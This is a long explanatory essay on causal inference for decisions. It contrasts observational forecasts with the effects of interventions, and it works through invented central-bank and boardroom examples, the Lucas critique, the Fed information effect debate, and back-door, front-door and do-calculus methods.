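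Pearl (2018) argues in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* that it does, and with these figures his answer would be 8%. He defines do(obesity = x) as the smallest imaginable intervention that sets a person's obesity to x and changes nothing else directly, however doctors might bring it about in practice. On this view consistency is a theorem rather than an assumption, and it seems to fail only when people confuse a state with the method used to reach it. He compares obesity with tyre pressure. You can't change the pressure without changing something else, such as the amount of air, but it still makes sense to ask how pressure affects how bumpy a ride is.

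Pearl's 8% is useful even though no patient can get it, since people always lose weight by some particular means. A doctor assessing a new slimming drug can start from 8% and adjust for the drug's side effects. Pearl similarly argues for studying the effect of smoking on cancer rather than only the effect of cigarette advertising. The effect of smoking is a stable biological fact that helps people assess advertising bans, taxes and school programmes in many countries.

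Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, object more broadly that a rule against questions without a feasible intervention would exclude obvious causes. Heat waves kill people, for example, though nobody can prevent a heat wave. The questions allowed would also change as new interventions became available, since researchers regarded high cholesterol as a cause of heart disease long before they had statins to lower it.

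These replies defend obesity as a subject for science, but they don't help a doctor decide what to recommend. Pearl suggests a separate operator that names the means, for questions about a particular method. He also accepts that a partly specified action, such as "exercise at least half an hour each day", gives a range of values unless you add assumptions. So Hernán and Taubman's advice seems right for decisions. It applies well beyond medicine, because people often ask about states when they can only choose actions. A finance minister who asks "What if inflation were 2%?" should instead ask about whatever she would do to get inflation there.

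Naming the means also makes a study easier to use. NEJM Clinician describes a Swedish study that followed 4,047 obese people, 2,010 of whom had weight-loss surgery, for an average of 11 years. Fewer people died in the surgery group, according to Macmillan's *Infographic 26.8 Weight-Loss Surgery Saves Lives*. This is relevant to deciding whether to operate. But the surgery group also lost more weight, so the study doesn't show whether surgery prevents more deaths than exercise that leads to the same weight loss. Treatment also varied within each group. The surgery group had three types of operation, and the other group's care ranged from no treatment to lifestyle changes. The infographic describes that second group as receiving "only weight-loss counseling", which is not quite the same comparison.

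### A surprise and a lasting rule

Two versions of a policy can also look identical when they are introduced. A government that offers firms a tax credit for buying machines may intend it to last a year or permanently, and the firms' response depends on which they believe. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas used this example to argue that models can forecast the economy well and still be useless for choosing policies.

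A $100 machine and a 10% credit illustrate his argument. Lucas assumes that capital costs firms 14% a year and that 15% of each machine wears out every year. A firm that buys with the credit saves $10, which is worth $11.40 a year later. But if the credit is permanent, new machines will still cost $90 next year, so the remaining 85% of the firm's machine will be worth $76.50 instead of $85. That $8.50 loss leaves the firm only $2.90 better off. If the credit ends after a year, the used machine will be worth the full $85 and the firm will gain the whole $11.40.

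Firms also delay investment when they expect a credit to return. Lucas considers a credit that is absent for five years on average and then lasts one year. In a year without it, there is a one-in-five chance that it returns the next year, so buying a machine now carries an expected loss of 0.2 × $8.50 = $1.70. Switching the credit on therefore raises the net benefit of buying now by $11.40 + $1.70 = $13.10, about 4.5 times the $2.90 from a permanent credit. In his model, the increase in investment is larger by the same ratio. For a credit that comes and goes every other year, the ratio is about 7. Lucas expected somewhat smaller ratios in reality, where firms take longer to adjust. Even so, economists who assumed that firms saw every tax change as permanent could underestimate the effect of a temporary credit several-fold.

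The relationships in a forecasting model, such as how much firms invest at a given price, depend on people's expectations about policy. When the policy changes, those expectations change and the old relationships no longer hold. The modularity condition therefore fails, because the other functions in the causal model also depend on the policy.

"What if the central bank cuts rates?" can mean two things. If it means one unexpected cut, the forecaster should hold fixed people's beliefs about how the bank behaves, and therefore their usual responses. If it means a new rule that people come to expect, the forecaster should hold fixed what people want and are able to do, and let their expectations and habits change. Lucas thought economists could scientifically compare only rules, because nobody can predict how people will react to a series of unexplained decisions. His claim seems too strong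 for a single small surprise, which people may take for the variation they are used to.

Advice about interest rates can reverse depending on whether the central bank announces its path in advance or surprises the public each quarter. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, compared these two cases for an American policymaker choosing a path at the start of 2006 for the next eight quarters. Under the usual method, which treats the estimated effects of policy as exact, the recommended path had a different shape and sign in the two cases. A method that allowed for uncertainty gave steadier advice, which was to raise rates first and partly lower them later. The surprise case also required large surprises for several quarters in a row, and it is hard to believe that people would keep being surprised.

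Evidence about surprises can sometimes answer the question about rules. In *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, McKay and Wolf (2023) prove that this works if researchers know the effects of enough different surprises, including news about future rates, and if people care only about the rates they expect, not the reasons for them. The second condition fails when people learn from a rate change something that the bank knows and they don't. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) describes the result as a limit on when the method applies, not as an answer to Lucas. McKay and Wolf also think their method is better suited to comparing ways to steady the economy than to evaluating a change to the inflation target.

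### Actions that come with other actions

A board that fires its chief executive may also freeze large projects and promise shareholders a new strategy. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has objected to the do-operator because real policies change many things at once, some of them unforeseen. Pearl replies that the method can handle several simultaneous changes if the model describes them. In practice, the person asking what happens if we do X has to list those changes.

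One way to sort the list is to ask what would happen without X. If the board would freeze the projects anyway because sales are falling, the freeze belongs on both sides of the comparison. If it would freeze them only after a dismissal, the freeze is part of the action. Other people's responses, such as a rival's attempt to hire the departing executive, are part of the effect, and the question should leave them open. Adding "assuming no retaliation" to a question about a no-fly zone changes it to a question about a different and probably more favorable scenario.

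The same sorting applies to later steps. *Control VAR* (2025) shows that a policy surprise can reveal later policy steps that would have happened anyway, so its estimated effect includes theirs. If a rate cut is the first of six that the bank had already planned, the effect estimated from the record for that cut will include the effects of the other five.

Packages are a problem in trials too. *Are arms-based methods required to test the stable unit treatment value assumption* discusses a package of infection-prevention measures for intensive care patients. Different trials used different versions and got a range of results, so it isn't clear which version their combined result describes. A hospital manager considering one version would have to look at the trials that used a similar one.

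### A checklist for specifying the action

The table applies these points to the question "What happens to unemployment if the central bank cuts interest rates?" The bank and the dates are invented.

| Item | What was left open | One way to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The bank by its own choice, or a government that overrules it | The bank's rate-setting committee |
| When | Any meeting | 10 March 2027 |
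| By what means | Size of the cut, and anything done with it | From 4% to 3.75%, with no other new measures |
| Announced how | Expected or not, one-off or lasting | A surprise, which the bank describes as a one-off |
| Compared with what | No change, a smaller cut or a later one | 4% in March, with the same statement about later rates |
| Which earlier facts stay fixed | The state of the economy | Everything up to 9 March, including a recent fall in hiring |
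| Outcome and date | Which measure of unemployment, and by when | The official rate for December 2027, as first published |

Before: "What happens to unemployment if the central bank cuts interest rates?"

A more exact version of the question is "Suppose that on 10 March 2027 the central bank's rate-setting committee unexpectedly lowers its main rate from 4% to 3.75%, takes no other new measures, and says that this is a one-off and that it will set later rates in its usual way. Now suppose instead that it keeps the rate at 4% and says the same about later rates. Everything up to 9 March is identical in both cases, including the recent fall in hiring. In each case, how likely is the official unemployment rate for December 2027, as first published, to be higher than the rate for January 2027?"

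The answer should be two probabilities. If the fall in hiring means the economy is in bad shape, and past cuts in bad times were the same kind as this one, the probabilities are 60% with the cut and 80% without it, using the earlier invented figures.

A government that wants to give the bank a standing instruction, such as to cut interest rates by a quarter of a point whenever unemployment has risen for three months running, needs to fill in the table differently. The action is the instruction itself, the announcement has to include how long the instruction will last, and the forecaster should allow firms and households to change their plans once they expect the cuts.

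## What the decision to act reveals about the decision-maker

Even if a question names the bank, the date and the size of the rate cut, a forecaster may still give the observational answer, because they can infer other facts from the bank's decision. The size of the resulting error depends on how much they can infer and how much the inferred facts matter for the outcome.

### The size of the gap

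Let z stand for what the officials know when they vote, which in the invented country is whether the economy is bad or good. An onlooker who sees a cut averages over the states of the economy in the proportions found at meetings with a cut:

P(Y | x) = sum over z of P(Y | x, z) × P(z | x)

A government that imposes the cut needs the proportions found at all meetings, provided that z is the only confounder:

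P(Y | do(x)) = sum over z of P(Y | x, z) × P(z)

Subtracting one from the other gives the gap:

P(Y | x) − P(Y | do(x)) = sum over z of P(Y | x, z) × [P(z | x) − P(z)]

The square bracket is the amount by which seeing the action should change your mind about z. A cut moves the probability of a bad economy from 30% to 79%, and a decision not to cut moves it from 30% to 5%. Putting in the chances of rising unemployment from the earlier table gives

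gap for a cut = 0.6 × (0.794 − 0.3) + 0.1 × (0.206 − 0.7) ≈ +0.25

gap for no cut = 0.8 × (0.045 − 0.3) + 0.2 × (0.955 − 0.7) ≈ −0.15

So the observational forecast is 25 points too high after a cut and 15 points too low after no cut. These errors add up to the 40-point difference between the cut's apparent harm and its true benefit.

When z has only two values, the sum simplifies to a product:

gap = [P(Y | x, bad) − P(Y | x, good)] × [P(bad | x) − P(bad)]

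For a cut, the gap is 0.5 × 0.494, and it would be zero if either factor were zero. A secret therefore distorts a forecast about jobs only if it both matters for jobs and influenced the vote.

The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed futarchy, calls the resulting error decision selection bias. In *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision is based on information that the forecast lacked.

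### What an outsider can infer

Some of the decision-maker's private information consists of facts about the world. For example, the Federal Reserve compiles the official figures on American industrial production, so its officials may know them before anyone else. An investor who sees an unexpected rate cut might reasonably guess that the next figures will be poor.

A decision can also reveal the decision-maker's character or intentions. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* discusses a 2022 play-money market on whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat that year. The market put the chance at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine (a ban on aircraft, which NATO would have to enforce against Russian planes) and 5.4% if it didn't. Dynomight thinks this probably meant that traders expected the zone to cause escalation. But the declaration might also have shown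 that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought, and therefore more likely to send tanks as well. In that case, part of the 18% reflected the added risk from sending tanks. A cautious leader who declared a no-fly zone under pressure from allies, and had no intention of sending tanks, should have expected a risk lower than 18%.

Sometimes an outcome that is already getting worse prompts the decision. In another of Dynomight's examples, a recession makes a company lose money, its share price falls, and the board fires the chief executive. A forecaster who hears of the firing can infer that the shares have probably fallen. A partial remedy is to ask about the share price two years from now, given a firing within the next month, since a later price can't have caused an earlier firing. But the recession may still be going on in two years, so it remains a confounder.

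### What forecasters infer from the Federal Reserve

Economists have looked for this kind of inference in data on American interest rates. They began by asking why long-term rates usually rise when the Federal Reserve raises short-term rates, even though tighter policy should reduce inflation and so lower rates in the distant future. A common explanation was that investors took the increase in short-term rates as a sign that the Federal Reserve had bad news about inflation.

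*Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (Romer and Romer, 1996) tested this with the forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepare before each rate-setting meeting, which are published only five years later. Romer and Romer compared the staff's inflation forecasts up to 1991 with those of commercial forecasters. When the two disagreed, actual inflation was on average about what the staff had forecast, so anyone who had both forecasts should have ignored the commercial one. They also estimated that when the Federal Reserve raised its rate by one percentage point, the staff's inflation forecast was on average about a quarter of a point above the commercial forecasts. The commercial forecasters then raised theirs by between 0.1 and 0.2 points, even though the rate increase was intended to reduce inflation.

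The evidence that rate changes signalled the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts was only marginally significant, and the staff's forecasting advantage over commercial forecasters later shrank. *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation* found that from 1992 to 2001 the advantage held only for inflation and only over a very short horizon.

Nakamura and Steinsson (2013), in *High Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality*, used a more precise measure of surprise: how much the prices of contracts tied to future interest rates changed in the 30 minutes around each scheduled announcement. Anything the public knew beforehand was already in the price, so the change should reflect only the surprise. They then compared these surprises with Blue Chip, a monthly survey of about 50 professional forecasters. Standard theory says that an unexpected rate rise should lower forecasts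 of economic growth. Instead, a surprise equivalent to one percentage point went with a rise of 1.59 points in forecast growth for the next quarter and 0.82 points for two quarters after that. Actual surprises were much smaller, typically around a twentieth of a point.

Nakamura and Steinsson argue that people who see an unexpected rate rise conclude that the Federal Reserve thinks the economy is strong, and become more optimistic themselves. Economists call this the Fed information effect. In their model, changed beliefs about the economy accounted for about two thirds (95% interval: 30% to 85%) of the response of inflation-adjusted interest rates to an announcement, and tighter policy accounted for the other third.

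If Nakamura and Steinsson are right, some of what people infer from a rate cut belongs in the answer to "what happens if the bank cuts?" When firms see a cut, become pessimistic and stop hiring, the cut has caused the lost jobs. When a forecaster sees a cut and concludes that a recession was already coming, the cut hasn't caused that recession. Nakamura and Steinsson separate the two cases by comparing the announcement with a world in which the economy is in the same condition but the Federal Reserve hasn't yet revealed it. Much of the news would have come out later from other sources, and for that part the announcement only makes people learn it sooner. A question to a predictor should likewise describe the state of the economy and add that the public doesn't yet know it.

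### A rival explanation

Bauer and Swanson (2023) think, in *An Alternative Explanation for the “Fed Information Effect”*, that forecasters and the Federal Reserve were both reacting to the same public news. The Blue Chip survey is taken at the start of the month, the rate announcement comes around the 17th on average, and the government usually publishes a jobs report in between. A strong report leads forecasters to expect more growth. It also leads the Federal Reserve to raise rates by more than markets had expected, because investors underestimate how strongly the Federal Reserve reacts to good news. Growth forecasts and rate surprises then rise together, although neither affects the other.

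They first reproduced the puzzling result on the same 120 announcements. A surprise rise of one point was associated with a 0.92-point increase in forecast growth, averaged over the next three quarters. The observations that most influenced this figure came from months when the economy was clearly weakening, such as March 2001 and January 2008, or strengthening, such as November 1999. With a longer sample of 217 announcements from 1990 to 2019, the figure was 0.33 and not statistically significant. When they controlled for economic news, including jobs reports and share prices, it became −0.59, the sign that standard theory predicts.

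Bauer and Swanson also wrote to all 52 forecasters in the Blue Chip panel, and 36 replied. If interest rates were unexpectedly high, 18 said they would lower their growth forecasts, 13 said they would not change them, 5 said it would depend and none said they would raise them. One said the Federal Reserve's forecasts were often "off by a lot". Bauer and Swanson acknowledge that people who sell forecasts have a reason to say they don't need anyone else's, so the regressions seem to me stronger evidence than the survey.

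Neither piece of evidence rules out an information effect. Marek Jarociński and Peter Karadi sorted rate surprises by whether share prices rose or fell at the same moment. Shares normally fall when rates are unexpectedly high, so a rise suggests that investors have heard good news about the economy. *It's not always about the money, sometimes it's about sending a message* (2021) gives an example from 30 January 2002, when the Federal Reserve left its rate unchanged after a year of cuts. Share prices rose, and the *New York Times* reported that investors took the decision as a sign that the economy might be stabilising. However, Bauer and Swanson found that shares moved in the normal direction for nine of the ten announcements that contributed most to Nakamura and Steinsson's result. *Monetary Policy Forecast Errors and Inflation Compensation under Sovereign Stress in Brazil* (2026) still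 lists central bank information as a competing explanation for market movements around announcements.

Both sides agree that 0.92 is not the effect of higher interest rates on growth, but they disagree about whether forecasters learned the good news from the Federal Reserve or already knew it. If Bauer and Swanson are right, the sign changed once the analysis included the news the Federal Reserve was responding to.

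### When the predictor knows the reasons

The same thing happens in general when a predictor knows the reasons for a decision. Let k be all the facts that the decision depends on, and let u be everything else that affects the outcome. To say that the decision depends only on k means that, once you know k, whatever else tips the decision one way or the other has nothing to do with u. Learning of the decision then tells you nothing more about u, so P(u | x, k) = P(u | k). The gap formula, applied only to occasions that share the same k, becomes

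P(Y | x, k) − P(Y | do(x), k) = sum over u of P(Y | x, k, u) × [P(u | x, k) − P(u | k)] = 0

because every square bracket is zero. The observational and interventional readings therefore agree for a predictor that knows k.

In the invented country, k is the state of the economy. Given that the economy is bad, a predictor forecasts 60% with a cut and 80% without one. The officials need these two figures, and an ordinary conditional forecast produced them.

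The predictor needs to know only what influenced the officials' decision, not everything that affects unemployment. Oil prices and bad harvests may matter a great deal, but they can't create a gap between the observational and interventional answers if the officials don't take them into account. The officials can list what they considered, so the task is much easier than listing every cause of unemployment, which nobody can do.

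Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, states the underlying condition as a kind of stability: for a given treatment, the outcome must have the same distribution whether people choose the treatment in their usual way or someone imposes it. He warns that this is often hard to justify in its simplest form. It is easier to justify when we know the reasons for people's choices, because the condition then has to hold only among cases with the same reasons.

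Knowing only some of the reasons for a decision can make the observational answer a worse estimate of the decision's effect than knowing none of them. In an invented example, 400 companies are split evenly into four groups according to whether they have falling sales, a secret takeover bid, both or neither. Falling sales make a fall in the share price more likely, a secret takeover bid makes it less likely, and each makes the board more likely to fire the chief executive. Firing him has no effect on the share price.

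| Company's situation | Boards that fire | Boards that don't | Chance that the shares fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 90 | 40% |
| Falling sales | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| Takeover bid | 40 | 60 | 20% |
| Both | 70 | 30 | 40% |

The shares fall at 64 of the 160 companies that fire and at 96 of the 240 that don't. Both rates are 40%, so a forecaster who knows nothing about sales or bids gets the effect of firing right, because the two biases cancel. If the board reveals that sales are falling but not whether there is a bid, the forecaster compares only companies with falling sales. Among these, the shares fall at 52 of the 110 that fire (47%) and 48 of the 90 that don't (53%). Firing now seems to protect the share price, because it is evidence of a bid.

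The prediction also depends on whether the predictor believes the list is complete. A forecaster who knows the economy is bad, but suspects officials are also worried about a failing bank, will still treat a cut as evidence of that worry.

### When the reasons leave no choice

Suppose the bank always cuts in a bad economy and never cuts in a good one. A predictor that knows the economy is bad then knows there will be a cut. Asked what happens without one, it has to compute

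P(rise | no cut, bad economy) = P(rise and no cut | bad economy) / P(no cut | bad economy) = 0 / 0

which has no value. No past meeting shows what happens when the bank leaves rates alone in a bad economy. The interventional question still has an answer (80%), but the predictor can't get it by conditioning on the decision. A language model will produce a number anyway, and a forecaster who gives one is relying on a theory of what rates do.

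*Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics* (2023) examines a related problem, in which one party judges another's treatment decisions by estimating how patients would have done without treatment. Even if the two parties share all their information, the estimate requires positivity, meaning that the treatment rule must leave every kind of patient a nonzero chance of going untreated.

Giving an action a probability slightly above zero is not much better than giving it zero if the predictor has any doubt about what it knows. Suppose the bank follows its strict rule of always cutting in a bad economy, and the description "the economy is bad" is wrong 1% of the time. If the predictor then learns that the bank didn't cut, it should conclude that the description was wrong. Its forecast will be 20% for no cut, the figure for a good economy, and 60% for a cut, which makes cutting look much worse than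 not cutting.

The original bank, which decides against its usual practice one time in ten, avoids this. With the same 1% chance of error, the probability that the economy is bad, given no cut, is

(0.99 × 0.1) / (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) ≈ 0.92

and the forecast for no cut is 0.92 × 0.8 + 0.08 × 0.2 ≈ 75%, which is close to the right answer. For the forecast to work, some chance of the other decision has to remain, and it has to be larger than the chance that the description is wrong. It must also come from something unrelated to the outcome, such as which officials happened to be ill that day. If it comes from a reason that nobody mentioned, it brings the gap back. An organisation can create this leftover chance on purpose by settling a few of its decisions by lottery.

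### Asking on your own behalf

The bank's officials learn nothing about the economy from their own cut. Similarly, in Dawid's example, someone deciding whether to take two aspirins for a headache already knows how bad the headache is.

The same problem arises when the person consults a predictor. People with bad headaches are presumably more likely to take aspirin, so headaches may last longer on average among those who take it. A prediction based only on "I take two aspirins" will reflect this. The person should therefore say how bad the headache is, along with anything else that influenced the choice, such as a fear of missing a meeting. Officials who consult a predictor should likewise describe the figures they have seen and how they interpret them. A language model may not use a fact even if the question includes it, so how to word the question is a separate problem.

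Officials have to keep some facts secret. If they know that a particular lender is about to fail, for example, naming it could start a run. They can usually still reveal what matters for the forecast, in this case that they have a confidential reason to expect banks to lend less.

Some reasons for a decision don't exist yet when the forecast is made. Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* describes a harmful sequence in which someone makes a forecast, new information arrives, and the decision-maker then uses it to decide. This causes a gap even if everyone always has the same information. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives the example of an American election between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush that has no effect on whether North Korea launches a nuclear attack. Kim Jong-un may lose power before the vote. If he stays (probability 4/7), the chance of an attack is 1/2,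 and if he doesn't, there will be no attack. The chance of an attack would therefore be 2/7 whichever candidate was made president. But Clinton wins more often when he stays, so the probability that he has stayed, given that she wins, is 2/3. The gap formula gives 1/2 × (2/3 − 4/7) = 1/21, and the forecast conditional on her victory is 1/3 instead of 2/7. For Bush it is 1/4.

Someone who asks in January about a decision due in June faces the same difficulty. The best remedy is to ask again just before deciding, once the facts are known, and Hanson's proposals for betting markets rely partly on this. A January question can still be useful if the asker truthfully states that the decision will depend only on what is known in January.

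### Reasons you cannot put into words

An experienced official may feel that a cut is right without being able to say why, and that feeling may still reflect something real about the economy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a casino example that Elias Bareinboim and colleagues devised in 2015, in which hidden factors influence both which of two slot machines attracts a player and how much each machine pays.

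In an invented example, a casino has two machines, and each pays out 15% of the time to players who are drawn to it and 45% of the time to players who are drawn to the other. Half the players are drawn to each machine. Players who follow their inclination win 15% of the time. An experiment that assigns machines at random finds that both pay out 30% of the time, which gives no reason to prefer either. But a player who notices which machine attracts her and plays the other one wins 45% of the time. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a similar casino in which learning methods that ignore the player's inclination do no better than guessing.

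The inclination stands in for reasons the player doesn't know she has, much as the craving did for the smoker. Bareinboim's rule is to choose the action with the best expected result given your inclination, which may mean acting against it. So a person who can't explain a preference should still mention it when asking about both options: "We are leaning towards a cut. What happens if we cut, and what happens if we don't?"

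Ordinary records contain only people who followed their inclination. They show how often players win on the machine that attracts them, but not how often those players would win on the other one. Bareinboim's algorithm has to learn that by having some of them play the other machine. Dawid similarly distinguishes the intention to treat a patient from the treatment itself, which almost always go together in medical records. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) points out that separating them by overruling a doctor or patient is often impossible or unethical. So mentioning an inclination will help only if the predictor has some other way of knowing what such inclinations usually reflect.

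### How to list your reasons

A board that is considering whether to fire its chief executive could make its list as follows.

1. Write down what would make you decide the other way. If the board would keep him had sales recovered in the spring, then the spring sales figures belong on the list.
2. Ask why the question has come up now and not a year ago. This usually uncovers whatever has been getting worse, which can be so familiar to the directors that they forget to mention it.
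3. Ask what a stranger would conclude about you from the decision. In another of Dynomight's examples, a billionaire has bought the company, and rumour says that he hates the chief executive and wants to ruin the business out of spite. A new owner who has no such plan should say so.
4. Cross off anything that has no bearing on the outcome, and anything that would happen only as a result of the decision, such as the chief executive's pay-off.
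5. Show the list to a colleague who doesn't know which way you are leaning, and ask how likely each option is. If she is confident that you will keep him and you are about to fire him, a reason is missing. If she is certain that you will fire him, and correct, the forecast for keeping him will have little behind it.
6. Estimate the effect of anything you must keep secret, using the two-factor version of the gap formula. Suppose the board knows of a confidential fraud inquiry that makes a fall in the share price 40 points more likely, whether or not he goes. If news of the firing would raise an outsider's probability of such an inquiry from 2% to 12%, the forecast for firing him is 0.4 × 0.10 = 4 points too high. The board should subtract those 4 points before comparing it with the forecast for keeping him.

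## Computing the effect of an action from observational forecasts

Officials who know their reasons for a decision can include them in the question, but others have to decide before those reasons exist. Suppose a finance minister in the invented country must decide in January whether to order a rate cut in June, whatever the economy is doing by then. She can't tell a predictor what state the economy will be in, but she can ask how likely each state is and what usually follows a cut in each one, then combine the answers herself. Both questions are observational, so she can put them to a predictor trained only to forecast.

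### Back-door adjustment

The calculation has three steps.

1. Ask for P(z), the chance of each state of the economy, without mentioning a cut. In the example this is 0.3 for bad and 0.7 for good.
2. Ask for P(Y | x, z), the chance that unemployment rises, for each decision in each state. With a cut it is 0.6 in a bad economy and 0.1 in a good one. Without a cut it is 0.8 and 0.2.
3. Average the answers from step 2, using the answers from step 1 as weights.

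P(Y | do(x)) = sum over z of P(Y | x, z) × P(z)

With these figures the formula gives the same answers as before, 25% with a cut and 38% without one.

The wording matters most in step 1. If the minister asks how likely a bad economy is "if the bank cuts in June", an accurate predictor will answer 79%, and the average will be the misleading 50%. The wording matters less in step 2, because the observational and interventional readings agree once the question specifies the state of the economy, so 0.6 is the right answer under either reading.

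She can also check whether the predictor's answers are consistent. If she asks how often the bank cuts in each state (0.9 and 0.1), she can calculate that the chance of a rise after an ordinary cut should be 50% and compare this with the predictor's direct answer. If the direct answer is 35%, at least one of the forecasts is wrong.

Five forecasts are enough here, but the minister would need 23 with three yes-or-no confounders and 3,071 with ten. A language model can answer that many questions, though a panel of human forecasters can't.

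The formula works only if z contains the right variables. Pearl (1995), *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, gives a test for this called the back-door criterion, which uses the causal graph. The criterion requires that z contain nothing X influences and that z block every back-door path, meaning every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow pointing into X.

A path here is any chain of arrows, whichever way they point. A path is blocked if z contains a variable on it, unless two arrows meet head to head at that variable, as they do at unemployment in "cut → unemployment ← economy". A head-to-head variable blocks the path on its own, but including it or anything it influences in z opens the path at that point.

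So z doesn't have to contain the confounder itself. If the officials judge the economy only from a published survey of employers, the survey result blocks the path from the cut back to the economy, even if nobody measures the economy directly. Pearl's example is a study of whether fumigating soil increases oat yields. Farmers choose which plots to fumigate, and their choice depends on last year's population of eelworms, a soil pest, which nobody counted. Under the assumptions in Pearl's graph, researchers can still calculate the effect of fumigation from the yields, the farmers' choices and three later eelworm counts.

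### The three rules of do-calculus

Back-door adjustment is a special case of Pearl's do-calculus, which has three rules for rewriting a probability that contains a "do". In each rule, x is an action, w is something observed, and z is the variable to drop or to switch between being observed and being set by an action.

1. You can ignore an observation: P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w). This holds if X and W block every path between Z and Y after you delete the arrows into X.
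2. You can replace an action with an observation: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w). This holds if X and W block every path between Z and Y after you delete the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z.
3. You can ignore an action: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w). This holds if X and W block every path between Z and Y after you delete the arrows into X and the arrows into Z, except arrows into any part of Z that influences W.

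The minister's formula takes two of these rules. Ordinary probability gives

P(rise | do(cut)) = sum over z of P(rise | do(cut), z) × P(z | do(cut)).

Rule 3 turns P(z | do(cut)) into P(z), because forcing a cut doesn't change the state of the economy that the bank would have been responding to. Rule 2 turns P(rise | do(cut), z) into P(rise | cut, z), because the only back-door path runs through the economy, and z blocks it. None of the resulting terms contains a "do", so a forecaster can supply them all.

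When the rules can remove every "do" in this way, the effect is identifiable, meaning that the graph and the observational probabilities allow only one answer. Pearl's 1995 article left open whether the rules could find every identifiable effect. *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (Huang and Valtorta, 2012) gives a 2006 proof that they can, and Ilya Shpitser and Pearl independently found another. Huang and Valtorta also show that rule 1 follows from the other two.

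This property is called completeness. It means that if no sequence of steps removes the "do", you cannot compute the effect from that graph and observational forecasts, however many forecasts you collect. In the simplest case, X affects Y and a hidden confounder affects both, as in the example of the two countries with identical records and opposite best policies. To compute the effect in such cases, you need an experiment, a measurement of some other variable or a stronger assumption.

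Completeness assumes that you have the probabilities of every combination of the observed variables. *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash, 2026) shows that completeness can fail if you have only some of them. In the paper's example, a hidden factor influences X and Z, X influences W, and Z influences T. The joint probabilities of X and Z, X and T, and Z and W are enough to work out how W and T are related, but the rules can't derive it. In the simplest version, the correlation between W and T is the X–T correlation times the Z–W correlation, divided by the X–Z correlation. This formula breaks down when X and Z are uncorrelated, and no single formula of the kind the rules produce covers every case. A minister who has asked for only a few of the possible forecasts therefore can't conclude from a failed derivation that no answer exists.

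### Front-door adjustment and instrumental variables

The rules sometimes let us compute the effect of an action even when nobody has measured the confounder. Suppose that a rate cut affects unemployment only by making business loans cheaper. Loans get cheaper after 75% of cuts and after 25% of decisions not to cut, whatever the state of the economy. The minister has no data on the state of the economy, only the following record. Its figures are invented and agree with the earlier table.

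| Decision | Loans get cheaper | Meetings per 1,000 | Chance that unemployment rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut | Yes | 255 | 0.407 |
| Cut | No | 85 | 0.766 |
| No cut | Yes | 165 | 0.070 |
| No cut | No | 495 | 0.280 |

She first works out what cheaper loans do to unemployment. The economy confounds loans and unemployment only through the bank's decision, so she can adjust for the decision, which is a cut 34% of the time:

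P(rise | do(cheaper loans)) = 0.34 × 0.407 + 0.66 × 0.070 ≈ 0.185

P(rise | do(no cheaper loans)) = 0.34 × 0.766 + 0.66 × 0.280 ≈ 0.445

She then averages these according to how often each decision makes loans cheaper:

P(rise | do(cut)) = 0.75 × 0.185 + 0.25 × 0.445 = 0.25

P(rise | do(no cut)) = 0.25 × 0.185 + 0.75 × 0.445 = 0.38

These are the right answers, and she got them without knowing anything about the state of the economy. Writing m for the price of loans and x′ for each possible decision, the general front-door formula is

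P(y | do(x)) = sum over m of P(m | x) × [sum over x′ of P(y | x′, m) × P(x′)].

Front-door adjustment requires that the whole effect of X on Y goes through a mediator m, that nothing confounds X and m, and that X blocks every back-door path between m and Y. Pearl uses the example of smoking, which might cause lung cancer only through tar in the lungs, while an unknown gene influences both smoking and cancer. The conditions look doubtful for interest rates, because a cut can also affect jobs by weakening the currency, and lenders may charge more in a bad economy whatever the central bank does.

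An instrumental variable is something that changes how often X happens but has no other connection with Y. Suppose that when one particular official is ill, cuts are 10 percentage points more common and rises in unemployment are 1.3 points less common. If the illness can affect unemployment only through the vote, dividing the two differences gives an effect of 1.3 / 10 = 0.13, or a 13-point reduction in risk per cut. A forecaster can estimate both differences without any causal reasoning. But Pearl points out that the division gives the effect of X only under extra assumptions, for example that the effect is the same everywhere. In the example, a cut lowers the risk by 20 points in a bad economy and by 10 in a good one, so if the official's absence changes the vote only in bad economies, the division gives 20 points. Without such assumptions, an instrument gives only a range for the effect.

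### Where the calculation goes wrong

Leaving a confounder off the list is the most obvious mistake. Suppose that in one bad economy in five, the officials also know that a large lender is about to fail. They always cut when they know this, and the failure makes a rise in unemployment 15 points more likely whether or not they cut. By the gap formula, applied within bad economies, the forecast for no cut is 0.15 × 0.20 = 3 points too low, because none of the meetings without a cut had a failing lender. The forecast for a cut is only about 0.3 points too high. Adjusting for the economy alone therefore understates the benefit of cutting in a bad economy by a little over 3 points.

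Language models can help list possible confounders. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) gave four models summaries of published studies and asked each for the three most important unmeasured confounders. For a study of smoking and lung scarring, all four proposed workplace dust exposure and genetic susceptibility, both of which earlier research supports.

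Adjusting for every available variable, to avoid omitting one, can introduce errors. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) uses 17 small graphs to show which variables help and which do harm. The classic mistake is to adjust for a consequence of X. Suppose the minister adjusts for loan prices as well as the economy, as though loan prices were another confounder. She then compares cuts and non-cuts that left loans equally cheap. She gets 32% with a cut and 32% without one, because cuts work only through loan prices, which she has held constant, and she wrongly concludes that cuts do nothing.

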